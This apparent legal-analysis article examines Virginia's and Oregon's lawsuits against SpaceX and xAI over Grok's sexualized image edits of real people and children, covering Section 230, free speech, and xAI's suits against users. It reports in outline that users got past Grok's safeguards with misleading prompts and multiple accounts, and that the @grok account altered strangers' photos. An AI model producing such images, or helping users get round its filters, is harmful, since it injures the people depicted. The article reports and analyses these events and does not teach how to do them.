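SpaceX has responded to the states publicly but has not yet answered them in court. A spokesperson for SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) issued a statement on 23 November, and by 5 December news outlets had reported no further response from any of the four defendants.

In the statement, which Silverman quotes almost in full, the company says that protecting children is "non-negotiable" and that sexual content involving minors has "no place on X or in Grok". It says the same of explicit images of real people made without their consent. It blames people who deliberately broke the terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and wants prosecutors to charge them. The company says it "acted promptly" to tighten the protections when some of them found ways to misuse Grok Imagine.

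SpaceX and the attorneys general condemn much of the same material but disagree about who is to blame for it. SpaceX did not answer most of the states' accusations.

| What the states allege | What the company said on 23 November |
|---|---|
| Grok lacked adequate testing and filters when the image tools came out | Filters now check requests and pictures; nothing about December 2025 |
| The companies were slow to fix the gaps | They "acted promptly" |
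| They promised consumers protections that did not exist | No reply |
| They hid risks they knew about | No reply |
| They used spicy mode to attract users | No reply |
| The @grok account altered strangers' photographs on X | People misused Grok Imagine; nothing about @grok |

Readers can infer little from the gaps, because companies rarely answer a complaint point by point on the day a state files it. Their lawyers usually want them to say little, since the other side can use their words as evidence. But both suits depend on the alleged false promises, so the companies will eventually have to defend what they told consumers.

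SpaceX will also have to be more exact about dates. It says the misuse happened "earlier this year", although the surge of images began in the last days of December 2025. That may just be loose wording, but Virginia says the image tools reached all users in December, and a court will want to know which protections were in place then.

### The argument that the user is responsible

SpaceX mainly argues that the person who writes the prompt is responsible for the picture. Musk made this argument in a post on January 6, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026). He wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

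Grok makes images only when someone asks for them. The user chooses the photograph and usually knows who is in it and whether that person agreed, which a filter is much less able to determine. The company's rules forbid sexual edits of real people, and criminal law already punishes people who make CSAM. On this view, Grok is like a camera or a photo editor, and people don't normally blame a camera's manufacturer for what its owner photographs. In a July lawsuit, xAI called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026).

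Musk's comparison with uploading leaves out Grok's role in making the image. Someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it, but Grok can make one from an innocent photograph and a sentence. Unlike a camera, Grok also refuses some requests, and the company decides which. Because the company makes that choice and has sold a setting called "Spicy", it is hard to call Grok a neutral tool.

The argument is much stronger when a user hides what he is doing. If a request looks harmless and the photograph shows an adult, even a careful company may be unable to tell that the person did not consent. The argument is weakest for plain requests made in public, where users did not have to trick Grok.

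The user and the company can both be to blame. Techdirt quotes the young woman's lawyers in the Wyoming case, who allege that her stepfather chose Grok because it was "less restrictive than other AI models". If so, he is to blame for what he did, but the company's design still affected which tool he picked and how much he could make with it.

### The suits against users

xAI acted on the argument on 14 July 2026, when it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, in federal court in Texas. The authorities had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, reports xAI's allegation that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and minors and tried to make Grok turn them into explicit images. The company says he used several accounts and wrote prompts meant to mislead Grok, according to Maruf. These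 are allegations too, and the reports of the suit include no reply from Harwood.

The lawsuit is about a contract. xAI says that Harwood broke its terms of service and its acceptable use policy, and asks for:

- a declaration that he broke the terms
- damages, without naming an amount
- an order permanently banning him from Grok
- repayment of what it may have to spend if the people he pictured sue xAI

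The last request relies on an indemnity clause in the terms, under which users agree to cover xAI's losses and legal fees from claims related to "your User Content or Outputs". Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, found no sign that any of the people pictured had sued xAI, so it was unclear what the company would recover. Even with the indemnity, if one of them sued and won, xAI would still owe her damages and then have to try to collect the money from Harwood.

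*xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes xAI's case against Harwood as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over what the company's own system produced. Microsoft sued a group in 2024 for making harmful images with an AI tool it offered, but it accused them of stealing access keys and hacking the service. Tech Brew notes that there is no evidence Harwood hacked Grok. According to reports on the complaint, he got around the safeguards by typing requests.

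More suits followed. In late August, Madata.GR's *Η xAI του Έλον Μασκ μηνύει χρήστες του Grok για deepfakes* (2026), a Greek news report, referred to legal action against "users", in the plural. By November the company had sued at least two people in the United States. Coverage of the states' lawsuits mentions the Harwood case but no ruling in it.

Masnick criticized the case even though he has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do. He called Harwood's alleged conduct "genuinely monstrous", but thought it wrong for xAI to ask one user to pay for the fallout while omitting from its complaint that it had "built and promoted the machine".

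### What the Harwood complaint gives each side

Virginia accuses the companies of overstating how much they enforce their rules. In response, they can point to substantial numbers in xAI's complaint. xAI wrote that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and that its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had led to at least 244 arrests.

They also show the limits of punishing users afterward. xAI counted 73,604 reports, or about 300 for every arrest. The share of reported people who are arrested may be higher than that suggests, because arrests can come long after reports and one person can be the subject of many. But even if every suspended account had taken part in the January surge, each would have had to make an average of about 57 images to account for the estimated three million sexualized images. Unless they made that many, many people who made such images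 kept their accounts, perhaps because a bikini picture did not always break the rules.

The company's July complaint may help the states. It alleges outright that Harwood used Grok to generate CSAM and explicit images of people without their consent, whereas on 23 November the company wrote only that people "tried to use" Grok Imagine to make this material and that some "found ways to misuse" it. The complaint is the developer's own account of its safeguards failing, so its lawyers will have trouble disputing in Richmond or Portland that such failures happened.

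xAI also quoted the rules that it says Harwood broke. One forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", or otherwise altering a real person's likeness to show them in "an intimate or sexual context". That wording seems broad enough to cover many of the bikini edits. If the rule was already in force in December 2025, the company had foreseen this use of Grok clearly enough to ban it by name, and its own @grok account then spent days doing what the rule forbade. If xAI added the rule after the scandal, it shows only that the company learned from it. Reports of the complaint don't give the rule's date.

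### Using the terms against people in the pictures

The company has also used its terms of service against someone who says she is a victim. When Ashley St. Clair sued in January over sexual images of her, xAI sued her in Texas the same day, according to UNB. It said she had broken a term requiring users to bring their lawsuits in Texas, but did not accuse her of making any images.

In April, St. Clair called X.AI's suit against her "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360, *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*, 2026). X.AI later asked the court to let the case proceed (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

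In a privacy case, a federal judge in California ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens do not make these terms conspicuous enough to establish that users agreed to them, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The ruling concerned where a user could sue, but its reasoning could make it harder for the company to hold other users to the same terms.

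The company has a better argument about X. In a proposed class action, it said three users had each twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and then kept using their accounts, KQED reports. It added that three judges in the same district had already enforced X's Texas clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen, and that one plaintiff opened his account in March 2009. Separately, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California judge refused to pause a deepfake class action or send it to Texas.

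None of this should bind Virginia or Oregon. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that an employee's agreement to arbitrate did not bind a federal agency that sued the employer, because the agency had never agreed to it. The decision interpreted federal law, but the same reasoning fits an attorney general who sues under a state statute.

### The London case

SpaceXSI has given a fuller version of its argument in London, where the Labour MP Jess Asato is suing the company. ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) reported the start of the case in June. Asato claims misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, and says the company's design and training of Grok made the sexualized images of her possible. Oregon's claim about missing safeguards also criticizes Grok's design, but under a different law.

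The company denies liability. According to Claims Journal, it argues in its written defense that because the images it left online are obviously fake, Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On this view, privacy law protects facts about a person, and an obviously invented picture reveals none.

Asato can reply by citing *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), an English dispute over a book about the singer Loreena McKennitt. The Court of Appeal said the question was whether information is private, not whether it is true. The company can answer that readers might have believed the book, while nobody would believe these pictures, but that argument gets weaker as the fakes become more realistic. A person can also feel exposed by a sexual picture that everyone knows is fake, and the judge will have to decide whether privacy law covers that.

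On data protection, SpaceXSI says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". British data protection law puts most of the responsibility on whoever decides why and how to use someone's personal data, so the company is probably trying to show that the users made that decision.

Asato replied that SpaceXSI "wants to have it both ways". She said it admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add its own graphic details, collected pictures from across the internet, and published the results from an account it controls. But it also claims, in her words, to be a "neutral bystander".

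Her point about rewriting may be the most damaging. Some image systems use a language model to expand a short request into a longer description before generating the image. If Grok did this and added sexual detail the user had not asked for, the company still would not have written the user's prompt, but that prompt would account for only part of the image.

That is Asato's description of the company's admissions, and the wording of the defense itself might be more guarded. SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, which filed it, is also a defendant in both Virginia's and Oregon's cases, so the states could generally use what it admitted in London as evidence against it.

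The argument about obvious fakes would help the company much less in the United States, because the states are suing over what it told consumers. If Grok makes an edit the company promised to block, that promise is broken whether or not anyone mistakes the result for a photograph.

### Does user misconduct answer the states?

If a stranger got @grok to put someone into revealing clothing after X's announcement of 14 January, the announcement was wrong, even if the stranger broke the terms of service.

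His conduct can still affect whether X was at fault. Suppose X had tried 10,000 hostile prompts before making its announcement, and the block had stopped every one. If he then found a new way around the block, X would have had good reason to believe its announcement. Virginia's law has a defense for honest mistakes made despite reasonable precautions, and Oregon would struggle to show that X should have known the announcement was false. If X had run no tests, his use of the same trick would do little for X's defense, because X would have had no basis for the announcement.

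The user did the same thing in both versions, so the companies need records of what they had tested, and when, as well as proof that users behaved badly. Those records would also show whether users had to work "aggressively", which the Reuters tests give reason to doubt.

Both attorneys general rejected the company's account in their CBS interview. According to Bearing Drift, Jones found it jarring how simple and accessible the technology was, nearly the opposite of the company's description of determined attackers. Rayfield said that a company can't endanger children to build a business model and "when you do you're going to be held accountable".

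The argument that users are to blame is most directly relevant to Oregon's claim that releasing Grok without adequate safeguards was unconscionable. The companies can argue that criminals caused the harm and that no tool can be made completely safe from them. Oregon's best reply is that the misuse was foreseeable. If xAI wrote a rule against "undressing" people before the release, that would be good evidence of this.

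### Criticism from outside the company

Few people outside SpaceX seem to have publicly criticized the two suits. Early news coverage names no politician, trade group or scholar who opposes them. Several objections are easy to anticipate, though, and critics have raised two of them in similar disputes.

Nobody in the coverage accuses the two Democratic attorneys general of politically targeting Musk, who has worked closely with President Trump, and SpaceX did not do so in its statement. If someone does, the states can point to the bipartisan January letter, which said that Grok's outputs might violate state and federal civil and criminal laws, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. Republican officials also signed the letter, so the view that the conduct might be illegal is not limited to Democrats.

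Both states hired Matthew Platkin's firm. Critics of states hiring private lawyers worry that the lawyers have a financial interest in the case. A firm that takes a share of the money may prefer a large penalty to a strict court order that earns it nothing. Reports on the Grok suits do not cover how the states are paying the firm, so it is not clear that this concern applies.

Oregon faced the same question when Rayfield used two outside firms to sue the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (Jefferson Public Radio, 2025). Several out-of-state law firms had donated in support of his election campaign, and in August 2024 he promised to make decisions about hiring firms clear to the public. Platkin was still New Jersey's attorney general during the Coinbase dispute, so that dispute is not evidence about his firm. Publishing the contract in the Grok case would be a good way for Rayfield to keep his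 promise.

Paying a firm only if it wins also limits what the public would pay if the case failed. The risk of a conflict of interest is smaller if the attorney general, rather than the firm, decides whether to settle and on what terms.

A reasonable objection to regulating AI through consumer law is that judges are badly placed to decide how an image generator should work. Different states might order different safeguards, and companies would learn what the law required only after someone sued. No named critic in the coverage has made this argument against the two suits.

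Jones has already blamed federal inaction for leaving the job to the states, and he told CBS that Virginia would use every tool it has, however large the company. The objection is also weaker against Virginia's suit than against Oregon's, because judges have decided for decades whether advertisements are true, while Oregon asks for something closer to a ruling on design. Silverman reports that Oregon's complaint cites a policy brief on how to hold AI developers accountable for abusive images, which suggests that the state knows the question is unsettled.

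**Lawful adult content.** Strict filters can block content that adults are entitled to make. The closest real example of this objection concerns a Minnesota law against "nudify" apps, which xAI sued to block. Masnick writes in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the law had real problems, including that it was not narrowly tailored. He was not writing about Virginia or Oregon, whose consumer laws do not ban any kind of image.

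An injunction could still raise the concern. If a court ordered SpaceX to block every sexualized edit of a real person, a woman could not use Grok to make such an edit to a photo of herself, and a satirist could not use it to put a politician in a swimsuit. Such an order might also have blocked Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. It need not affect adult fiction about invented people if the filter can tell invented faces from real ones, though the filter will sometimes make mistakes.

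At least for real people, the states can reply that the rule xAI quoted against Harwood already bans sexual edits of them, and the quoted text makes no exception for people who consent. An order to enforce that rule would block little that the company claims to allow.

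## Could federal law or free-speech rights stop the cases?

Even if everything the states allege is true, the companies can argue that federal law prevents a state court from holding them liable. They could rely on Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for what other people post, or on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They could also argue that newer federal measures on intimate images and AI bar these suits. News outlets had reported no such argument in either case by 5 December, but Musk's companies have already invoked Section 230 and the First Amendment to challenge Minnesota laws.

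Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment looks likely to end the two cases. Section 230 mainly threatens claims about how X handled other people's posts, and the First Amendment would mainly limit what a judge could order.

### How Section 230 works

Section 230 prohibits treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also bars liability under any state law that conflicts with this rule. It has an exception for federal criminal law, but not for civil suits by state attorneys general.

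In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the federal appeals court for the western states reduced the provision to three questions, which many other courts also use:

1. Does the defendant provide or use an interactive computer service? X clearly does, and the Grok app and website probably count too.
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as a publisher? It usually does if the company could have avoided liability only by screening, editing or removing content.
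3. Did someone else provide the content?

The defendant is protected only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Suppose a man makes a fake nude of a colleague with a program other than Grok and posts it on X. If she sues X for letting the picture appear, all three answers are yes and X wins. X would probably win even if it had ignored her report of the picture. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the federal appeals court whose territory includes Virginia held that a complaint to the service does not remove the protection.

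### Who provided a Grok image?

The answer is much less clear if the man asks @grok to make the picture. Section 230 defines a provider of content as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so a picture can have more than one provider. The companies would lose their protection if Grok were partly responsible, even though the man asked for the picture.

The user supplied a photograph and a request, but the model generated the body in the finished picture from patterns it had learned in training. Baltimore relies on this in its own suit, where it calls Grok "the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool" and alleges that Grok did more than pass on material from third parties.

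The companies can reply that users control the tool. Courts have often protected services that give everyone the same neutral tools, and they ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), Section 230 protected a housing site for what users typed into an open comment box, but not for a questionnaire that made them state their sex and sexual orientation. Grok's output fits Section 230 badly because Grok contributes the sexual content itself, unlike a photo editor that only brightens a picture.

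The companies' best answer is that Grok added only what the user asked for. That is more convincing when the prompt was long and detailed than when it was a few words. It would be weaker still if the company's system rewrote requests to add graphic details, as Jess Asato alleges in London.

The US Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 protects content that an AI system generates. During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not protect text an AI system writes itself, because that goes beyond selecting other people's content. The Court then resolved the case without interpreting Section 230.

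A company does not lose Section 230 protection just because it uses AI. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a California federal court held that Section 230 protected X from claims over a suspended account, even though an AI system had allegedly selected the account. But the AI in that case analyzed a user's activity, whereas Grok generates new content.

If xAI made the picture, X Corp. could also argue, unlike xAI, that a separate company provided it and that X only hosted it. The legal separation that might help SpaceX avoid liability for its subsidiaries could therefore help X Corp. too. Baltimore tries to prevent this by alleging that the companies acted "jointly and in concert" in putting Grok on X. Virginia and Oregon will need evidence of who ran the @grok account and who decided it would reply publicly.

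### Promises, design and hosting

Section 230 protects the companies least against claims about their own statements, because they wrote those themselves. In *Barnes*, a case from Oregon, a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs, and she said a Yahoo employee promised to have the profiles removed. The appeals court held that she could not sue Yahoo merely for failing to remove them, but that Section 230 did not prevent her from suing over the broken promise.

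The same court made a similar distinction in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024). It let users of an anonymous messaging app sue over the app's promise to unmask and ban bullies, but not over a design that made bullying easy. A year later, in *Doe v. Grindr*, the court rejected a claim over a dating app's statement that it was designed to create a "safe and secure environment". The court considered the statement a description of how the app moderated content, not a specific promise.

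A more recent ruling also shows that calling a claim "deception" is not enough to avoid Section 230. On 28 September 2026, a California federal judge ruled that Section 230 barred consumers' claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The judge let the plaintiffs file a revised complaint.

Under these precedents, X's 14 January statement about edits by @grok is the safest for the states to use because it described a specific block. "Zero tolerance" looks more like Grindr's general assurance. However, Google and Grindr were sued over harm that other people caused through their services. If a court decides that Grok's pictures are the companies' own content, Section 230 would not protect the companies even from claims based on vague statements about those pictures.

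Virginia and Oregon also have to show that the companies made each statement. Baltimore cites a web page that described deepfakes as strictly prohibited in spicy mode, and attributes it to the companies. But the page's cited address is not on xAI's or X's own site, so another business may have written it.

Oregon's claim that releasing Grok without adequate safeguards was unconscionable is more vulnerable because it concerns Grok's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents could sue over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive too fast, because the danger came from the company's feature regardless of what anyone posted. The design claims in *Yolo* failed because they were really about messages from other users. Oregon's claim resembles *Lemmon* if Grok created the images and *Yolo* if users did, so it depends heavily on who a judge decides created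 them.

The states' case is weakest on X's hosting. Section 230 probably protects X fully when a user posts a fake made elsewhere, and it may do the same when a user downloads a Grok picture and reposts it. The states can still use slow removal as evidence that X misdescribed its enforcement, but a judge may be reluctant to order faster removal of other people's posts. Section 230 could therefore narrow an injunction even if it doesn't defeat the claim.

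### Virginia's ruling against TikTok

The court where Virginia is now suing SpaceX has already rejected these defenses in another of the state's cases. On 24 October 2025, the Richmond City Circuit Court let Virginia's Consumer Protection Act case against TikTok proceed on every count, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward*). The judge held that Section 230, the First Amendment and federal preemption did not bar the claims. Preemption is the rule that a valid federal law displaces a conflicting state law.

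Virginia had accused TikTok of designing its app to be addictive for teenagers and of deceiving parents, including by claiming the app was suitable for children over 12. The videos on TikTok come mostly from users, so TikTok had a better argument under Section 230 than Grok's developer has. That makes the ruling encouraging for Virginia.

The TikTok ruling does not bind the judge in the Grok case, though, because Virginia trial judges do not have to follow one another's decisions, even in the same courthouse. A decision by Virginia's Court of Appeals or Supreme Court would be binding, as would a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. The TikTok ruling was also preliminary. TikTok had filed a demurrer, which is an argument that the complaint fails even if all the facts it alleges are true, so the judge did not decide whether TikTok had deceived anyone. The ruling came about nine months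 after Virginia sued TikTok. At the same pace, a similar decision in the Grok case would come around the end of August 2027.

No appellate court in Oregon appears to have decided whether Section 230 bars a claim by the state under the UTPA. The nearest equivalent is an October 2024 ruling in the federal case that Oregon, Virginia and 31 other states brought against Meta. A judge in California held that Section 230 protected Meta from claims over several features of its apps, but let the states pursue claims that it had misled the public about safety. A judge in Portland may find that ruling and *Barnes* persuasive but does not have to follow either. Both suggest that Oregon's deception claims are safer than its design claim.

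### Does the First Amendment protect the companies?

The Supreme Court said in *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980) that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The companies therefore can't defend a false claim about Grok's filters as free speech if they made it to attract or keep users.

Some of what a company says about safety may not count as advertising. Baltimore relies partly on written testimony that X's chief executive at the time, Linda Yaccarino, gave the US Senate in January 2024. She was answering lawmakers rather than selling a product, and the First Amendment also protects the right to petition the government. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), X persuaded a federal appeals court to block parts of a California law that required social networks to report how they moderated content such as hate speech. The court did not consider those reports commercial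 speech. The states should therefore rely on statements aimed at consumers where possible, and be careful about asking a judge to make X publish its views on moderation.

Free-speech protection depends on the kind of image. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that sexual images of real children have no protection. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on sexual images of wholly invented children, although such images can still be illegal if they are obscene. The Court did not decide whether altered photographs of real children are protected. Several federal appeals courts have since held that they are not, because they harm the child shown.

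The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues more broadly that AI-generated pornographic images of children have no free-speech protection. That claim is too broad for images of invented children, but the states' cases are mainly about photographs of real children.

The First Amendment generally protects sexual images of adults unless they are obscene. Minnesota argues in the same brief that it does not protect nonconsensual ones, citing a 2020 decision by the state's Supreme Court. But Techdirt points out that the court accepted that the images were protected speech, and upheld the law in that case because the legislature had drafted it narrowly. A state can therefore restrict nonconsensual images, but it has to draft its law carefully on consent, intent and the type of picture. Bikini pictures are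 harder to restrict than nudes, and political satire is harder still.

Oregon's constitution protects sexual expression more strongly than the First Amendment does. The Oregon Supreme Court struck down the state's obscenity law in *State v. Henry* (1987). The companies could cite that decision against an order that blocked sexual images of consenting adults. It would help them much less against a claim of deception, since Oregon's courts have long accepted laws against fraud.

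Neither state has to prove that an image was unlawful, so these limits mostly affect what remedy a court could order. An order to stop making false statements would raise few free-speech problems, but an order to block every sexualized edit would raise many more.

### A tension in the companies' defenses

The companies would have a stronger Section 230 defense if users were considered the creators of Grok's images, but that would make it harder to claim the images as the companies' own speech under the First Amendment. xAI described Grok's output as "images and videos that users create" when it challenged the Minnesota law, according to the state's brief. Minnesota replied that xAI therefore had no speech of its own to defend. A company can sometimes raise its users' rights instead, but Minnesota argued that xAI could not, because it forbids its users from making nudified images of real people.

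The people suing have the opposite difficulty, because Baltimore calls Grok the creator of the images to avoid Section 230, while Minnesota calls it a tool that expresses nothing. Both descriptions can be right if Grok makes a picture without the company expressing an idea through it, as a factory makes an object. Courts have barely considered this argument about image generators.

### How xAI has fought state laws

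xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about things like loans, jobs and school admissions. As Woodruff (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*, reports, the company argued that the law imposed "onerous, nationwide requirements" that burdened its constitutional rights. It also said that Colorado would be putting its own political preferences ahead of a national need for American dominance in AI.

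The companies could make a similar argument against an order from Richmond or Portland that forced them to redesign Grok for the whole country. The argument is weaker against the underlying claims, because Virginia and Oregon are using general consumer laws, whereas Colorado wrote new duties specifically for AI developers. A company would also struggle to claim a constitutional right to give consumers in every state false information about its product.

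The Minnesota case is closer in subject. Since 1 August, Minnesota has banned tools that let people turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part not visible in the original. xAI sued on 27 July. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI argues the definition of an intimate part is too broad and covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public. According to Minnesota's brief, xAI also objected that the law had no exceptions for consent or political satire and made companies liable even if they had tried to prevent the images.

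xAI lost in the trial court. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. In the second ruling, which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes, he wrote that if xAI "genuinely feared irreparable harm" it would have acted faster. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

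On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put Minnesota's law on hold while xAI pursues its case, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was a single sentence with no explanation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges must have thought xAI's request had some merit, but nobody outside the court can tell whether they agreed with its free-speech argument. The court's rulings do not bind courts in Virginia or Oregon.

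The objections to Minnesota's law also don't fully apply to consumer laws that don't ban any type of image. Minnesota's maximum penalty is $500,000 for each use, 200 times Virginia's ordinary cap and 20 times Oregon's. Techdirt reports that the ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, supported an early version of the law but opposed the final one because it thought the balance with free speech was wrong.

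Minnesota's brief may even help the two states seek injunctions. It cites an xAI witness's statement that the company can selectively disable the image-editing features the law covers. If that is right, the companies will find it harder to argue that a court could protect people only by shutting down Grok Imagine.

X also invoked Section 230 in a separate case against Minnesota over the state's law on election deepfakes. In July 2025 a federal court let X pursue that argument but paused its constitutional claims, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that Judge Laura Provinzino later rejected the Section 230 argument without deciding the First Amendment claim. X was challenging a whole criminal law before anyone had used it against the company,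 so the ruling does not show how Section 230 would apply to a particular Grok image.

### Does the Take It Down Act replace state law?

The Take It Down Act, a federal law passed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including realistic fakes. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty.

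The companies could argue that Congress has now decided what platforms must do about these images. xAI made a related argument in Minnesota, citing the act as a less restrictive alternative to the state's ban. Minnesota replied that removal comes too late, because the harm happens when the tool makes the picture, and that someone must first find the picture and report it.

The act contains no general statement that it replaces state consumer law. Without one, the companies would need to show that they could not obey both laws, or that the states' claims would interfere with what Congress wanted. Neither seems likely, since X can remove an image within 48 hours and also tell the truth about its filters.

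The act also leaves out much of what the states allege. Its definition of an intimate image covers nudity and sexual conduct, so it doesn't cover most bikini pictures. It covers fakes only if a reasonable person could not tell them from real images. The removal duty applies to platforms that mainly host users' content, which probably excludes pictures made privately in the Grok app. The duty also did not exist in January, when X made some of the statements at issue.

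### Federal policy on AI

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that regulated AI. The White House gave more details of its approach in March and exempted general consumer-protection laws that also apply to AI developers, according to the news site Technical.ly. The VCPA and the UTPA are both such laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law that would do so before the states sued.

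The federal government could still take sides despite the exemption. The US Justice Department sided with xAI in the Minnesota case, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). It would have more reason to intervene against Oregon's design claim than against Virginia's deception claims, because the design claim comes closer to regulating AI.

### Can the companies move the cases to federal court?

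Defendants who prefer federal court can move a case there if the plaintiff could have filed it there. This is called removal. The companies have 30 days after they formally receive a complaint to remove the case. If they do, the state can ask the federal judge to send it back.

Defendants can often remove a case to federal court when the two sides are citizens of different states, but not when a state sues for itself, because a state is not a citizen of any state. The companies might argue that Virginia is really suing on behalf of individual residents, but courts usually reject this when a state also seeks penalties and an injunction. In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court also refused to let companies remove a state's consumer case by treating it as a mass action by the residents who might receive money.

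The companies could also try to move the cases to federal court by arguing that they arise under federal law. Virginia and Oregon based their claims on their own statutes, though, and a federal defense isn't enough to move a case. A state judge can apply Section 230 even if it turns out to be the most important issue. The companies could still argue that the claims depend on a disputed federal question, such as the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. The states can answer that they only need to compare what the companies said with what Grok did.

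Baltimore's case moved to federal court in May, according to *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). This is less worrying for the states than it looks, because under *Moor v. County of Alameda* (1973) a city counts as a citizen of its state but the state itself does not. The companies could therefore use Baltimore's citizenship as a ground for removal, but they could not use that ground against Virginia or Oregon.

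### What courts have decided in earlier Grok cases

Baltimore sued in March 2026 under a city ordinance, and no ruling on Section 230 or the First Amendment has been reported in that case. Ben Yelin, a University of Maryland specialist, told Technical.ly that cities often do better with state consumer law than with local ordinances alone. Virginia and Oregon, as states, don't have to rely on local ordinances.

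A proposed class action before Judge P. Casey Pitts in San José has produced the most reported rulings of any of the suits by individuals. KQED reports that three of its four plaintiffs are X users who say Grok altered their photographs in the first five days of January. All three reported the pictures to X. The fourth is not alleged to have used X.

xAI has lost several procedural arguments there. On 30 July the judge let the plaintiffs remain anonymous because their fears of retaliation were reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. His refusal to pause the case or send it to Texas followed on 28 September, Law360 reports. Those rulings decided how and where the case would proceed, not whether xAI was responsible for the pictures.

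Minnesota's brief lists several other suits. Five children are suing in a California class action, and two Arkansas families sued in late July over alleged CSAM of their daughters, who are under 15. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another class action, in which the plaintiff alleges that xAI reused abusive outputs to train Grok. If she can prove that, xAI would find it much harder to call itself a neutral tool, because it would have chosen to train Grok on the images.

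| Case | Latest reported ruling or step | Ruling on Section 230 or free speech |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore's consumer suit | Moved to federal court, May 2026 | None reported |
| San José class action | No pause or transfer, 28 September 2026 | None reported |
| Class action by five children | Revised complaint, 7 July 2026 | None reported |
| Arkansas families | Suits filed, 23 and 29 July 2026 | None reported |
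| Class action over Grok's training | Suit filed, August 2026 | None reported |
| xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban | Law on hold, 2 October 2026 | No decision on free speech |

The individuals depend more than the states on a finding that Grok created the pictures, because many of them want compensation for the pictures themselves. If a judge in one of their cases holds that users were the only creators, Oregon's design claim would be at risk, but both states could still sue over specific promises. The companies would lose most of the protection Section 230 could give them against either state if a judge holds that Grok was a creator.
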